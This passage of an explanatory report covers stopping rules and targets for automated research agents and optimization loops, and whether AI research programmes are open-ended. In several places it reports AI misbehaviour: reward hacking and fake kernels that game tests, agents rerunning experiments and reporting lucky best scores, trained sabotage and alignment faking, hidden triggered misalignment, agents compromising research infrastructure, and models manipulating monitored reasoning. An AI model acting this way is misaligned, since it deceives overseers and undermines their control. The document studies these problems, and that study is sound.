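| AI co-scientist | Elo rating | None | A supervisor agent decides | None described |
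| Kosmos | None | None | It judges the objective met, or 12 hours pass | Built in, but not as a number |

Budgets are the most common default for ending a run. The systems with a built-in standard for "enough" mostly apply it to something other than a research score, such as a working prototype or an answered question. ADK-Rust's optimizer is the exception, but it tunes an agent's instructions rather than searching for new results.

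### An option that nobody may use

The existence of a target option doesn't show that people use it. GEPA has one, but its official settings page says most users need to set only the limit on evaluator calls. The stopping guide calls that limit the most common stopping condition. Neither page reports how many runs stop at a target.

Studies that compare systems, such as the one by Oved and colleagues, give every system the same fixed budget. This makes the results easier to compare, but it means these studies also can't show how often people with a practical problem stop when a result is good enough.

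A default setting is also weak evidence of what a particular run did. ShinkaEvolve, for example, comes with preset configurations that can override its default of 50 generations, so an auditor needs the run's actual settings.

Even then, the record may not show why a particular run ended. An example script in Gradient-Free-Optimizers infers the reason afterwards from the number of iterations and the best score. If the search ended early without reaching its target, the script can only list the cause as "early stopping or time limit". If the search reached its target on the last iteration allowed, the script gives no reason. A loop could avoid both problems by recording which rule ended it when it stops.

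## Choosing a stopping rule or a target, and counting what it costs

A run can stop too early and miss improvements, or stop too late and waste compute on attempts that achieve nothing. Which mistake is worse depends on what the result is for. A kernel that will run in a data center for years justifies a much longer search than one a student needs for a single experiment, even if the two searches have reached the same score.

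### Budgets and no-progress windows

A fixed budget is the easiest stopping rule to set. The user knows in advance how much the run will use, doesn't need to know anything about the score, and can compare systems by giving each the same amount. But the run ends when the budget is used up, regardless of how the search is going. In Pelleriti and colleagues' study, the typical mathematical run found nothing better in its last quarter, and a run that was still improving at iteration 100 would have stopped there too.

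A no-progress window adapts to how the search is going, but its length is hard to choose. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of beating the best score so far, the chance that *w* attempts in a row fail is (1 − *p*)ʷ. In Karpathy's two-day run, about 1 attempt in 35 was an improvement. At that rate, a window of 35 attempts would have a 36% chance of ending the run in any one gap between improvements. A window of 104 attempts lowers this to 5%, but over the run's 20 gaps it would still have ended the run early about two times in three. To get through all 20 gaps with 95% probability, the window would have to be 206 attempts long, and the run would then train for 17 hours after its last improvement before stopping. Gains usually get rarer as a search goes on, so the later gaps would need an even longer window.

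Noise can also prolong a run, because every lucky score restarts the no-progress count. The user can prevent this by setting a minimum gain. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes such a rule at the video company HeyGen, where Claude Code was speeding up a video decoder. The agent cut the running time from 14.47 seconds to 6.64, then got stuck trying compiler settings that each changed the time by a fraction of a percent. The staff added instructions to treat any change below 1% as noise and to try a structural change after two such gains in a row. A few experiments later, the agent reorganized the decoder's caching and the time fell to 4.82 seconds, then to 4.79 by the end of the run. A short no-progress window could have ended the run at 2.2 times the original speed instead of 3.0.

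Somov recommends stopping only when progress has stalled and a profile of the program shows no headroom, with no cap on the number of experiments. In HeyGen's run, the profile showed the GPU busy 99.8% of the time, almost all of it on one kind of operation. Such a profile is weaker evidence than a calculated hardware limit, because a GPU can be busy all the time while doing far less arithmetic than its peak rate allows. Without a cap, an agent that never produces such a profile would keep running experiments.

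Requiring a minimum gain can also keep an agent from finishing too soon. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* describes a run in which the supervising program did not let the agent finish with a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline.

### When the next attempt isn't worth its cost

A stopping rule based only on a budget or a window doesn't account for whether an improvement is worth the price of finding it. Suppose a company will spend $120,000 running a program over the next year, and each attempt to speed it up costs $40. The next attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a success would save 1% of the running cost, or $1,200. The expected gain is $60, so the attempt is worth making. Later in the search, the chance of success has fallen to 2% and a typical success saves 0.5%. The expected gain is now $12, so the company should stop. If the company needed the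 program for only one month, the first attempt would have an expected gain of $5, and the company shouldn't start the search.

In symbols, the search should continue while

E[max(*s* − *b*, 0)] > *c*

where *s* is the next attempt's score, *b* the best score so far and *c* the cost of an attempt, in the same units as the score. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, give an example of how to convert the units. Someone who would spend 1,000 seconds to raise a model's accuracy by 0.01 values each second at 0.00001.

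Their rule builds on a problem known as Pandora's box, which Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Each box holds an unknown prize and costs something to open, and the player keeps the best prize found. If the boxes are all alike, independent and in unlimited supply, the best policy is to fix a target in advance and stop at the first prize that reaches it. The target is the value of *b* at which the expected gain equals the cost. Suppose the attempts produce models whose accuracy follows a bell curve with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points. At the exchange rate above, the targets are as follows:

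| Time per attempt | Cost, in points of accuracy | Target | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 0.3 | 91.3% | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 0.03 | 93.6% | 27 |
| 3 seconds | 0.003 | 95.2% | 210 |

A user who maximizes accuracy minus cost behaves like a satisficer, stopping once a result reaches a target. That target depends on the cost of each attempt, so it rises when attempts cost less, even if the user's needs haven't changed.

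Real attempts aren't independent, because each result changes what the user expects from the next. Bayesian optimization handles this by fitting a probabilistic model to the results so far. Xie and colleagues use the model to estimate the expected improvement from every untried option, and stop when none is worth the cost of trying it. They prove that this rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first evaluation, counting both lost quality and money spent. This is a weak guarantee, but many of the combinations they tested did not meet it.

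On 35 hyperparameter-tuning tasks, Xie and colleagues' stopping rule ranked among the best three of seven rules on 21 to 28 tasks, depending on the set-up. On two of three tasks that involved choosing the size of a neural network, simpler rules did better, including one that stopped after five evaluations without progress. Because the model's early estimates fluctuate, Xie and colleagues don't let any rule stop a search during its first 20 evaluations.

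The rule would be harder to apply to a system like AlphaEvolve, because nobody has a reliable model of the chance that a language model's next program will be better. The rule also accounts for only the next attempt, so, like autoresearch, it can miss changes that help only in combination.

### Testing whether worthwhile gains have ended

A user can do without a model of the whole search by testing whether recent candidates still bring worthwhile gains. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, do this for systems that repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions. The user sets ε, the smallest gain worth another round. In each round, the system compares the new instructions with the current ones on the same questions. For each question, *X* is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 if they do equally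 well. The evidence for stopping starts at 1, and every question multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − *X*)

where λ, which is at most 0.5, controls how strongly each answer counts. The run ends when the evidence reaches 1/δ. With the settings in the main experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that threshold is 20.

Suppose λ is fixed at 0.4 and the new instructions change no answers. Each question multiplies the evidence by 1.004, so a round of 200 questions multiplies it by 2.2. After four rounds the evidence reaches 24 and the run stops. With only 24 questions per round, the run would take 32 rounds to stop. In the main experiments, λ adjusts to earlier results. The test also starts a fresh count in every round so that large early gains don't hide a later stall.

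| Test | Stopped at round | Tokens saved | Accuracy after early stop | Accuracy of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

The accuracies come from questions neither run had used. The savings are large, but the OfficeQA comparison is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 6.4. On a spreadsheet test, accuracy kept climbing, from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, and the rule correctly did not stop the run.

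Yin and colleagues also estimate when the worthwhile gains ended and return the version from just before that point. In a mathematics test, the rule stopped the run at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. The full run would have later accepted instructions telling the model to answer "A" without reasoning, which scored well because "A" was so often the right answer. The rule avoided this reward hack because the real gains had ended long before the hack appeared, not because it detects reward hacking.

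The test gives only a modest guarantee against stopping too early. If worthwhile gains continue indefinitely, it runs for at least 1/δ rounds on average before stopping by mistake. With δ at 0.05, that is 20 rounds, or half of a 40-round run. Setting δ to 0.01 would raise this minimum average to 100 rounds and, in the example with 200 questions, delay a correct stop by only two rounds. The test needs right-or-wrong answers, so it can't be used directly on running times.

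### Nvidia's replay of 59 kernel problems

For GPU kernels, a run can stop when little improvement is physically possible. Hari and colleagues tested this using logs of completed runs, in which their agents had made 40 attempts on each of 59 KernelBench problems. They worked out where a stopping rule would have ended each search and compared the best kernel found by then with the best of all 40 attempts.

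They tested two rules, each of which applied only once a kernel was faster than PyTorch. One stopped work on a problem when the best running time was within a margin *m* of the hardware limit *L*:

best time ≤ (1 + *m*) × *L*

For the matrix product discussed earlier, which has a limit of 0.139 milliseconds, a 25% margin stops the search at 0.174 milliseconds and a 100% margin stops it at 0.278. The other rule stopped the search after a set window without progress. When the researchers combined the two, whichever applied first ended the search. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 with the simplified programming language and guidance from the hardware limit.

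| Margin | Window | Tokens saved | Speedup kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 15% | 99.6% |
| 100% | none | 20% | 97% |
| 300% | none | 42% | 90% |
| 25% | 16 attempts | 33% | 96% |
| 100% | 16 attempts | 36% | 94% |
| 100% | 4 attempts | 61% | 85% |

The 25% margin loses almost no speedup because it ends only searches with little room left to improve. Adding the 16-attempt window lowers the geometric mean speedup from 2.65 to 2.55. The four-attempt window saves the most tokens, but it also ends searches that are stuck far from the limit and might still have made progress.

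Whether a saving is worthwhile depends on how much the kernels will run. If a full search costs $1,000 in tokens, the policy with a 100% margin and a four-attempt window saves $610, but it keeps only 85% of the speedup, so the kernels take about 18% longer to run. It loses money overall if running the full search's kernels over their lifetime would cost more than about $3,500. The 25% margin saves only $150, but it keeps 99.6% of the speedup, so the kernels take 0.4% longer and the policy saves money until that lifetime cost passes about $37,000. Tokens are only part of the cost of searching. In one run that the researchers timed, compiling, running and profiling kernels took 79% of the time.

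Hari and colleagues summarize each policy by the share of speedup kept divided by the share of tokens used. The 25% margin scores 1.17, and the 100% margin with a four-attempt window scores 2.18. Used alone, the measure rewards stopping far too soon, because doing nothing keeps PyTorch's speed for no tokens and gets an infinite score. The researchers therefore considered only policies that kept at least 95% of the speedup. The best of these saved 19% to 43% of tokens across nine combinations of model and set-up.

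The best settings depended on the model. GPT-5-mini seldom got close to the hardware limit, so changing the margin had little effect, and a four-attempt window worked best. GPT-5.2 did better with a 16-attempt window when it used the simplified language. The researchers chose the settings for each set-up from 48 combinations after seeing the results on the same 59 problems, so the savings would probably be somewhat smaller on new problems.

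Replay has other limits. It can't show how an agent would behave if it knew about the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked differently when told it had four hours instead of eight. In some of Nvidia's set-ups, the agent carried notes from one problem to the next, and stopping early would have changed those notes. The researchers had also removed kernels that gamed the test before replaying the logs. In a live run, a fake kernel could meet the margin and end the search, so the review for cheating would have to come before the decision to stop.

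Hari and colleagues propose giving the saved attempts to problems with more headroom. The fastest kernels from all their runs were 3.9 times as fast as PyTorch, and the hardware limit would allow 7.5 times, so there is plenty of headroom left. But replay can't show what the extra attempts would have found. If the team spends them, stopping early on one problem moves the search somewhere more useful but saves no money overall.

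### More runs or longer runs

Saved attempts can also be used to restart the same problem from scratch. Each run builds on its early results, so a run that starts badly may stay in the wrong part of the search space. Suppose one run in ten finds a good approach, always within its first 50 attempts. A single run of 200 attempts then succeeds 10% of the time, but four separate runs of 50 succeed at least once 34% of the time. If the good approach took at least 150 attempts to find, the four short runs would never succeed.

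Oved and colleagues measured this trade-off on five tasks, using the logs from their 40 runs of each system on each task. They calculated the expected best score for every combination of run count and run length, up to the full 200 iterations. The table gives the best ways to divide about 800 candidates on three of the tasks, written as runs × iterations. The PRISM task involves scheduling work on servers that run language models.

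| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Cloudcast | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

In seven of the nine cases, the best division used more than four runs and stopped each before iteration 200. Two of those seven are unreliable because the best AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve programs for transaction scheduling dropped some of the transactions. No run lasted more than 200 iterations, so the study doesn't show whether one run of 800 would have beaten four of 200. EvoX came close to the maximum length twice, which suggests it might have benefited from longer runs.

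Given all 8,000 candidates, EvoX reached its best expected score on PRISM with runs of 60 iterations. A longer run can't lower the best score found, so the other 140 iterations added nothing. On the circle-packing task, EvoX runs averaged 2.614 and the best of 40 reached 2.636, so matching AlphaEvolve's 2.635 would usually have taken more than one run.

Oved and colleagues could identify the best division only after completing the full set of runs, and they don't know how to predict it. A user can avoid guessing by setting one budget for the whole search and starting a new run whenever the current one goes a set window without progress.

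### Scores that level off at the target

A user who has a target still needs to rank the candidates that fall short of it. A capped score does this while treating everything above the target as equally good:

capped score = min(*s*, *T*)

Here *s* is the ordinary score and *T* is the target. In the tournament example, the user needed a program that wins six matches. The table adds two stronger programs, D and E, to the three candidates from that example.

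| Candidate | Matches won | Graded score | Capped at 6 | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4.15 | 4.15 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6.35 | 6.00 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 8.40 | 6.00 | 1 |

The capped and all-or-nothing scores both treat D and E as equals. But only the capped score ranks the candidates that fall short.

A cap on the score doesn't end a run. Once the search has found D, a loop that keeps only higher-scoring candidates will reject every later one, but it will go on generating and evaluating them until the budget runs out. If a separate rule stops the run at six wins, the ordinary graded score works just as well as a capped one. A cap is more useful when the score combines several goals, because it can limit one of them, much as a memory constraint does, while the search keeps improving the others.

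### An agent that keeps making sure

A target may fail to limit an agent's effort if the agent can never be certain of having met it. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, gives the example of a magic broom with the seemingly limited task of filling a cauldron. If the broom maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability, even when it is already 99.9%.

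Capped scores have the same weakness when results are noisy. Suppose scores are capped at 6 and a program's score varies from one tournament to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its true average is 6, its capped score averages 5.80, because scores above 6 are cut to 6 while lower scores are unchanged. A program with a true average of 7 gets 5.996, and one with 8 gets slightly more, so the reward for improving becomes tiny but never reaches zero.

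No number of training runs can make an agent completely certain that a noisy score meets a target, so an agent that had to be certain would never finish. The usual solution is to specify how much certainty is enough and how much time or compute the agent may use to reach it. Suppose an autoresearch user wants a val_bpb of at most 0.9700, and the best model averages 0.9695 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between single runs. Being 95% confident that the true average meets the target takes 11 runs, or 55 minutes. Confidence of 99.9% takes 39 runs, and 99.9999% takes 91. The user should fix the number of runs beforehand, because checking after each one and stopping at the first favourable result makes a false pass more likely.

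This reply works best when a separate program enforces the limits. An agent that maximizes its chance of passing the 95% test could keep starting runs indefinitely to improve that chance, unless a script counts the runs and shuts it down at the limit. Soares was concerned with machines smarter than people, but many of the research agents described earlier quit with hours left, so a user today needs to guard against both running too long and quitting too early.

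### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard a system optimizes by choosing at random from the better options instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarized in its announcement *New paper* (2015). Suppose a language model writes 1,000 programs, and one of them gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. A maximizer would always choose it. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 10%, or 100 programs, so it chooses the exploit 1% of the time. That is ten times the 0.1% chance of drawing it from all 1,000. In general, a *q*-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from picking at random from the original set. The quantilizer's choice also scores lower on average than the maximizer's. If the scores follow a bell curve, it averages 1.8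 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

The protection depends on the original set. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the set to a heap of apples with one rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. An evolutionary search makes the set harder to trust, because the candidates chosen in each round become the parents of the next. If every round can make an exploit ten times as likely, three rounds can make it 1,000 times as likely. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

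*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that weaker optimization would hold back an agent's planning in general and is unlikely to provide enough protection to justify that loss. Nvidia's results show that stopping a search can sacrifice much less when the ceiling is known and the best candidate is already close to it.

### A run that is meant to finish

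A user can combine several of these rules. In *From Intents to Algorithms*, Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026) design a search for network-routing methods that has no target and ends after a set number of generations, evaluations, or generations without a meaningful improvement on validation data. They don't use the test data to decide when to stop, so it can still provide an independent check afterwards. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the agent must write down, before each experiment, a numerical result that would count as failure. To end the research, it must submit a status, a conclusion and a list of what it tested.

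The specification below adds a target. It is for an invented kernel that initially takes 100 microseconds and, because of hardware limits, cannot take less than 50.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Below 60 microseconds, another part of the service becomes the bottleneck |
| Score | Negated running time, without a cap |
| Gate | Output matches the reference program on new random inputs |
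| Target | 60 microseconds |
| Confirmation | A review for cheating, then 20 new timings that give 95% confidence in an average below 60 |
| No-progress window | After 16 attempts without a gain of at least 1%, start again from the original kernel |
| Budget | 160 attempts or $300, including confirmation, enforced by a script |
| If the budget runs out | Return the fastest kernel that passed review and report that it missed the target |
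| Record | Every attempt, every restart and the rule that ended the run |
| Afterwards | No further run unless the service needs a faster kernel |

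## Judging whether the run, the agent or the programme is open-ended

The specification for the invented kernel limits the goal, the run and the programme. Existing systems usually leave at least one of these open.

| Case | Goal | Run | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented kernel | 60 microseconds | 160 attempts or $300 | No further run without a new need |
| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | No target in the settings | 100 programs or 24 hours by default | Up to the customer |
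| autoresearch | No target | Until a person stops it | Continue "indefinitely" |
| NanoGPT speedrun | No target time | Each entrant decides | Each record becomes the next time to beat |

Someone who reads only the column for runs could reasonably call AlphaEvolve an ordinary tool with a spending limit. The speedrun could look like an endless demand for more speed to someone who reads only the column for programmes. Neither column describes the language model, and a system can maximize a score even if the model inside it doesn't have that aim.

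### Research as a set of bounded tasks

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that automated research needn't involve an agent with unlimited goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observes that AI research already consists of many separate jobs, such as designing, training and testing a component, and that different AI systems could take over these jobs one by one. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he described such systems as providing services "in bounded time with bounded resources".

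Drexler thinks that stronger optimization for a bounded task makes a system more limited, though people often assume the opposite. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, an optimizer that penalizes the use of computing power will leave out abilities the task doesn't need. He adds that designing the best system for a bounded task, on given hardware and in a reasonable time, is itself a bounded task, and so is designing the system that does the designing. Automation could therefore reach every level of research without an unlimited goal at any of them.

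Much of what these systems do fits this description. The autoresearch agent edits one file and trains for five minutes at a time, and AlphaEvolve changes only the code blocks the user has marked. Many research agents also stop hours before their time runs out, which would be unlikely if they were seeking endless improvement.

But Drexler adds the conditions that the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and that the score should penalize resource use and unwanted effects on people. Most of the scores described earlier lack these penalties. A kernel's score depends on its running time but not on the tokens used to find it, and Sakana's evaluator didn't penalize a kernel for reusing the reference program's answer.

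The race car comparison also fits today's systems less well than those of 2019. A translation program stays within its task because it can't do others, such as planning a route. Autoresearch uses a general-purpose coding agent that can do many other tasks, so keeping it to editing `train.py` depends on its instructions and file permissions. A later update of Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, keeps the services model and counts task-focused agents among its components.

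Drexler expects automation to raise progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound", and he doesn't claim that the whole process has a limit. So his argument supports calling the tasks, and perhaps the agents, bounded, but not the programme.

### Karpathy's "indefinitely" and the moving baseline

In the post announcing autoresearch, which Garry's List reproduces, Karpathy wrote that the goal was agents that make "the fastest research progress indefinitely and without any of your own involvement". This sets no limit on speed or duration. He was announcing a small repository that people might like to play with over a weekend, so the sentence shouldn't be read as a research plan. But he does expect the method to spread, and Kahn quotes his prediction that "all LLM frontier labs will do this", with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas up to larger ones, while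 people contribute "optionally".

Even a programme made up of modest goals can have no end if each result sets the next goal. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a public leaderboard for the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2. The record stood at 2.02 hours when autoresearch appeared, and the agent's changes brought it down to 1.80. The next entrant has to beat 1.80. If every round cut the time by the same 11%, the record after *k* rounds would be

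tₖ = 2.02 × 0.891ᵏ

which gives about 0.64 hours after ten rounds. Each round has a finishing line, but the formula never produces a time at which the next entrant has nothing left to beat. Only the hardware, or a loss of interest, would end the contest.

The case for calling the demand unlimited is stronger when a system speeds up the training of its own successors. Kahn points out that Autoresearch doesn't do this, because the agent tunes a different and much smaller model. AlphaEvolve comes closer, since it runs on Gemini models and its kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%. OpenAI has gone further. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

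The evaluation group METR has tried to measure how much this feedback matters at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the increase, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The feedback seems to be real, but its size is uncertain, and faster progress on well-defined tasks may not mean faster progress in the rest of research.

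### Does competition favour unlimited goals?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He calls this "the only way to remain at the frontier". He argues that progress in AI comes mainly from computing power, and that automated research is a more dramatic way of turning computing power into progress. In his view, a lab that declined to use it would fall behind and lose its influence over how the technology develops. He adds that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, which he considers the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

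Yet Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. He believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On his account, the lack of a limit comes more from rivalry between labs than from anyone's preference, and the labs could agree to set one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, also treats the pace as something people can control. He compares the think tank IFP's policy proposals to fitting a car with pedals and sensors, so that the industry can slow down in a crisis.

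Drexler disputes a related claim, that competition will push people into handing strategic decisions to AI. He accepts that it will push them to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading, but strategy allows more time. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person a list of excellent options, and even a hurried choice from that list will usually be good, so he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

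Drexler's argument suggests that a research lab may let agents choose the next experiment but has little reason to let them choose whether the programme continues. OpenAI describes its own practice this way in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which states that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text OpenAI's coding agents produce. That measure probably understates the agents' influence on direction, because a one-line suggestion can shape a week of experiments.

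Drexler and Pachocki can both be right. Humans could make every strategic decision at a lab, and pressure from rivals could still keep them from ever deciding to stop.

OpenAI's records from the summer of 2026 show that limiting some runs can mostly move the work elsewhere in the programme. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and training compute fell sharply. On 7 August it further restricted one model, GPT-6 Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only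 about 2%.

### A loop can maximize without a model that wants to

Another possibility is that the selection rule does the maximizing and the language model only proposes changes. In FunSearch, for instance, the model receives two earlier programs and writes the next one. The prompt doesn't need to mention that a run is taking place.

A selection rule can raise the score even when most proposed changes are bad. Suppose the effects of changes on the score follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 84% of changes lower the score. If the loop tests ten changes per round and keeps the best one whenever it beats the parent, the score rises by about 0.59 points per round on average. The process that generates the changes doesn't have to be designed to seek a higher score. When random edits replaced the language model in FunSearch, the search did worse, but the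 selection rule still kept whatever scored higher.

This explanation works less well when the model does more of the selecting:

| System | What the model can see | What decides which results to keep |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Two earlier programs | A separate program |
| AlphaEvolve | Several programs, their scores and the instructions | A separate program |
| autoresearch | The record of the run so far | The agent, following a written rule |
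| Epoch AI's test | The whole project | The agent, using its own judgment |

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that belong near the bottom of this table. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their approach to the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it, and they outperformed human researchers. This work requires an agent to use one experiment to decide on the next, so its planning helps raise the score.

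Epoch AI's test provides the clearest example. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical runs and reported the best one, although nothing in the surrounding software required this. In agents like these, the model itself does some of the maximizing.

An agent that plans towards a high score may do so only because someone asked for one. Claude Opus 5.5 did less work when it believed it had four hours instead of eight, which suggests that its effort depended a good deal on the assignment. A plan that covers many experiments shows that the model can pursue a goal over time, but not that it would choose that goal itself.

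### Does training on scores change behaviour elsewhere?

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and autoresearch don't change the weights of the model that writes the candidates, so a run can't give that model a lasting tendency to seek high scores. TTT-Discover does change the weights, but its users want the solution and have no further use for the model. Whether training creates such a tendency matters more for AI companies, which train models by reinforcement learning on thousands of scored tasks and then release them for general use.

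In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse on other tasks, sabotaging safety research in 12% of cases and pretending to share its trainers' aims in 50% of responses. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as often, but its behaviour on other tasks no longer got worse.

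Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the effect at the UK AI Security Institute with environments that weren't part of a company's own training. They only partly succeeded. A commenter on their post points out that misbehaviour was rare on every test except one, and that the error bars were wide. On average, misbehaviour was most common when the prompt asked the model to cheat, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result.

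Remedies may also conceal the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave bad behaviour in place but hidden behind contextual triggers. A model could then pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a trigger appears in its context.

Pachocki describes another way scores could change a model. He writes that a model with generally good dispositions can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend its reasoning as needed to reach the goal. He thinks this probably explains recent security incidents involving another company's model. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It could not identify a single cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common over successive models, and it suspects that changes to the training environments caused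 the decline. If so, training on scores can improve behaviour outside the task as well as damage it.

These studies and incidents are mostly about cheating and recklessness. They don't show whether a model that learns to raise an uncapped score without cheating also tries harder to raise scores on other tasks, or whether training with a target would prevent this. An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same tasks without cheating, one with an uncapped score and one with a score capped at a target, then check which copy overspends its budget on unrelated work.

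### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's measurements of its own research agents concern tasks that can end. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares that agents completed without human intervention:

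| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier review the agents' sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably made the sample favour work that is easy to check. The November comparison uses an updated method.

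OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could have a large effect on the success rate. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If 26% of the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks to 72%, the rate becomes 46%, although the agents are no better than before. Actual success rates differ by a similar amount between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Better agents and better choices by researchers probably both contributed to the increase.

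The 46% success rate also means that researchers still do much of the work of keeping the programme going. If a project consisted of five tasks, each with that chance of success and independent of the others, an agent would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time. Otherwise, a person would have to step in or start again. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as a layer of workers around people who decide what needs doing.

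The success rate can't exceed 100%, but there is no limit on how long the tasks can be. Once agents succeed at nearly all the tasks that take two to four hours, evaluators can move to tasks of four to eight hours, and then to tasks lasting days. The baseline then moves much as a speedrun record does, except that the work gets longer instead of the time getting shorter.

### Dated goals as milestones

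OpenAI also has goals with dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

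That can be consistent with agents finishing 46% of much shorter tasks without help the following month, because the definition requires only that the system *can* do the longer tasks and allows for human direction. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The definition sets no minimum success rate or maximum number of interventions, so an outsider can't check whether a system meets it in the way that a script can check whether a run has reached a target.

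Altman prefers a goal of this kind because he considers the term artificial general intelligence "hugely overloaded" and expects it to be a process over a number of years, according to remarks quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The company would rather set a date for an automated researcher and define what that means. A dated goal helps people plan and lets them see when they are late.

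But neither date works as a stopping rule. OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal and, in the same paragraph, reported strong progress towards the automated researcher, which was still 18 months away. Reaching that second goal would probably speed up the programme, since an automated researcher is meant to do more research.

### Inferring motives and aims from scores

A published score reveals little about an agent's motives, because agents with quite different motives can earn the same one. The usual way to express this is with odds:

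new odds = old odds × P(evidence | own drive) / P(evidence | instructions only)

An auditor who wants to know whether an agent has its own drive to raise scores, or is just following instructions, learns more from changing the instructions than from reading another high score. Suppose, using invented figures, that the auditor starts with a 20% estimate that the agent has such a drive. When told never to stop, an agent with the drive works all night in 95% of runs, and an agent without it does so in 90%. Seeing the agent work all night should therefore raise the estimate only to 21%. If the auditor removes the instruction and those figures become 60% and 10%, seeing the agent work all night should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

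An agent's notes can also help. Fable 5 admitted in its notes that it was repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score, which explains what it was doing far better than its final result does. Notes have become less reliable evidence, though. Pachocki says OpenAI is less and less able to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it.

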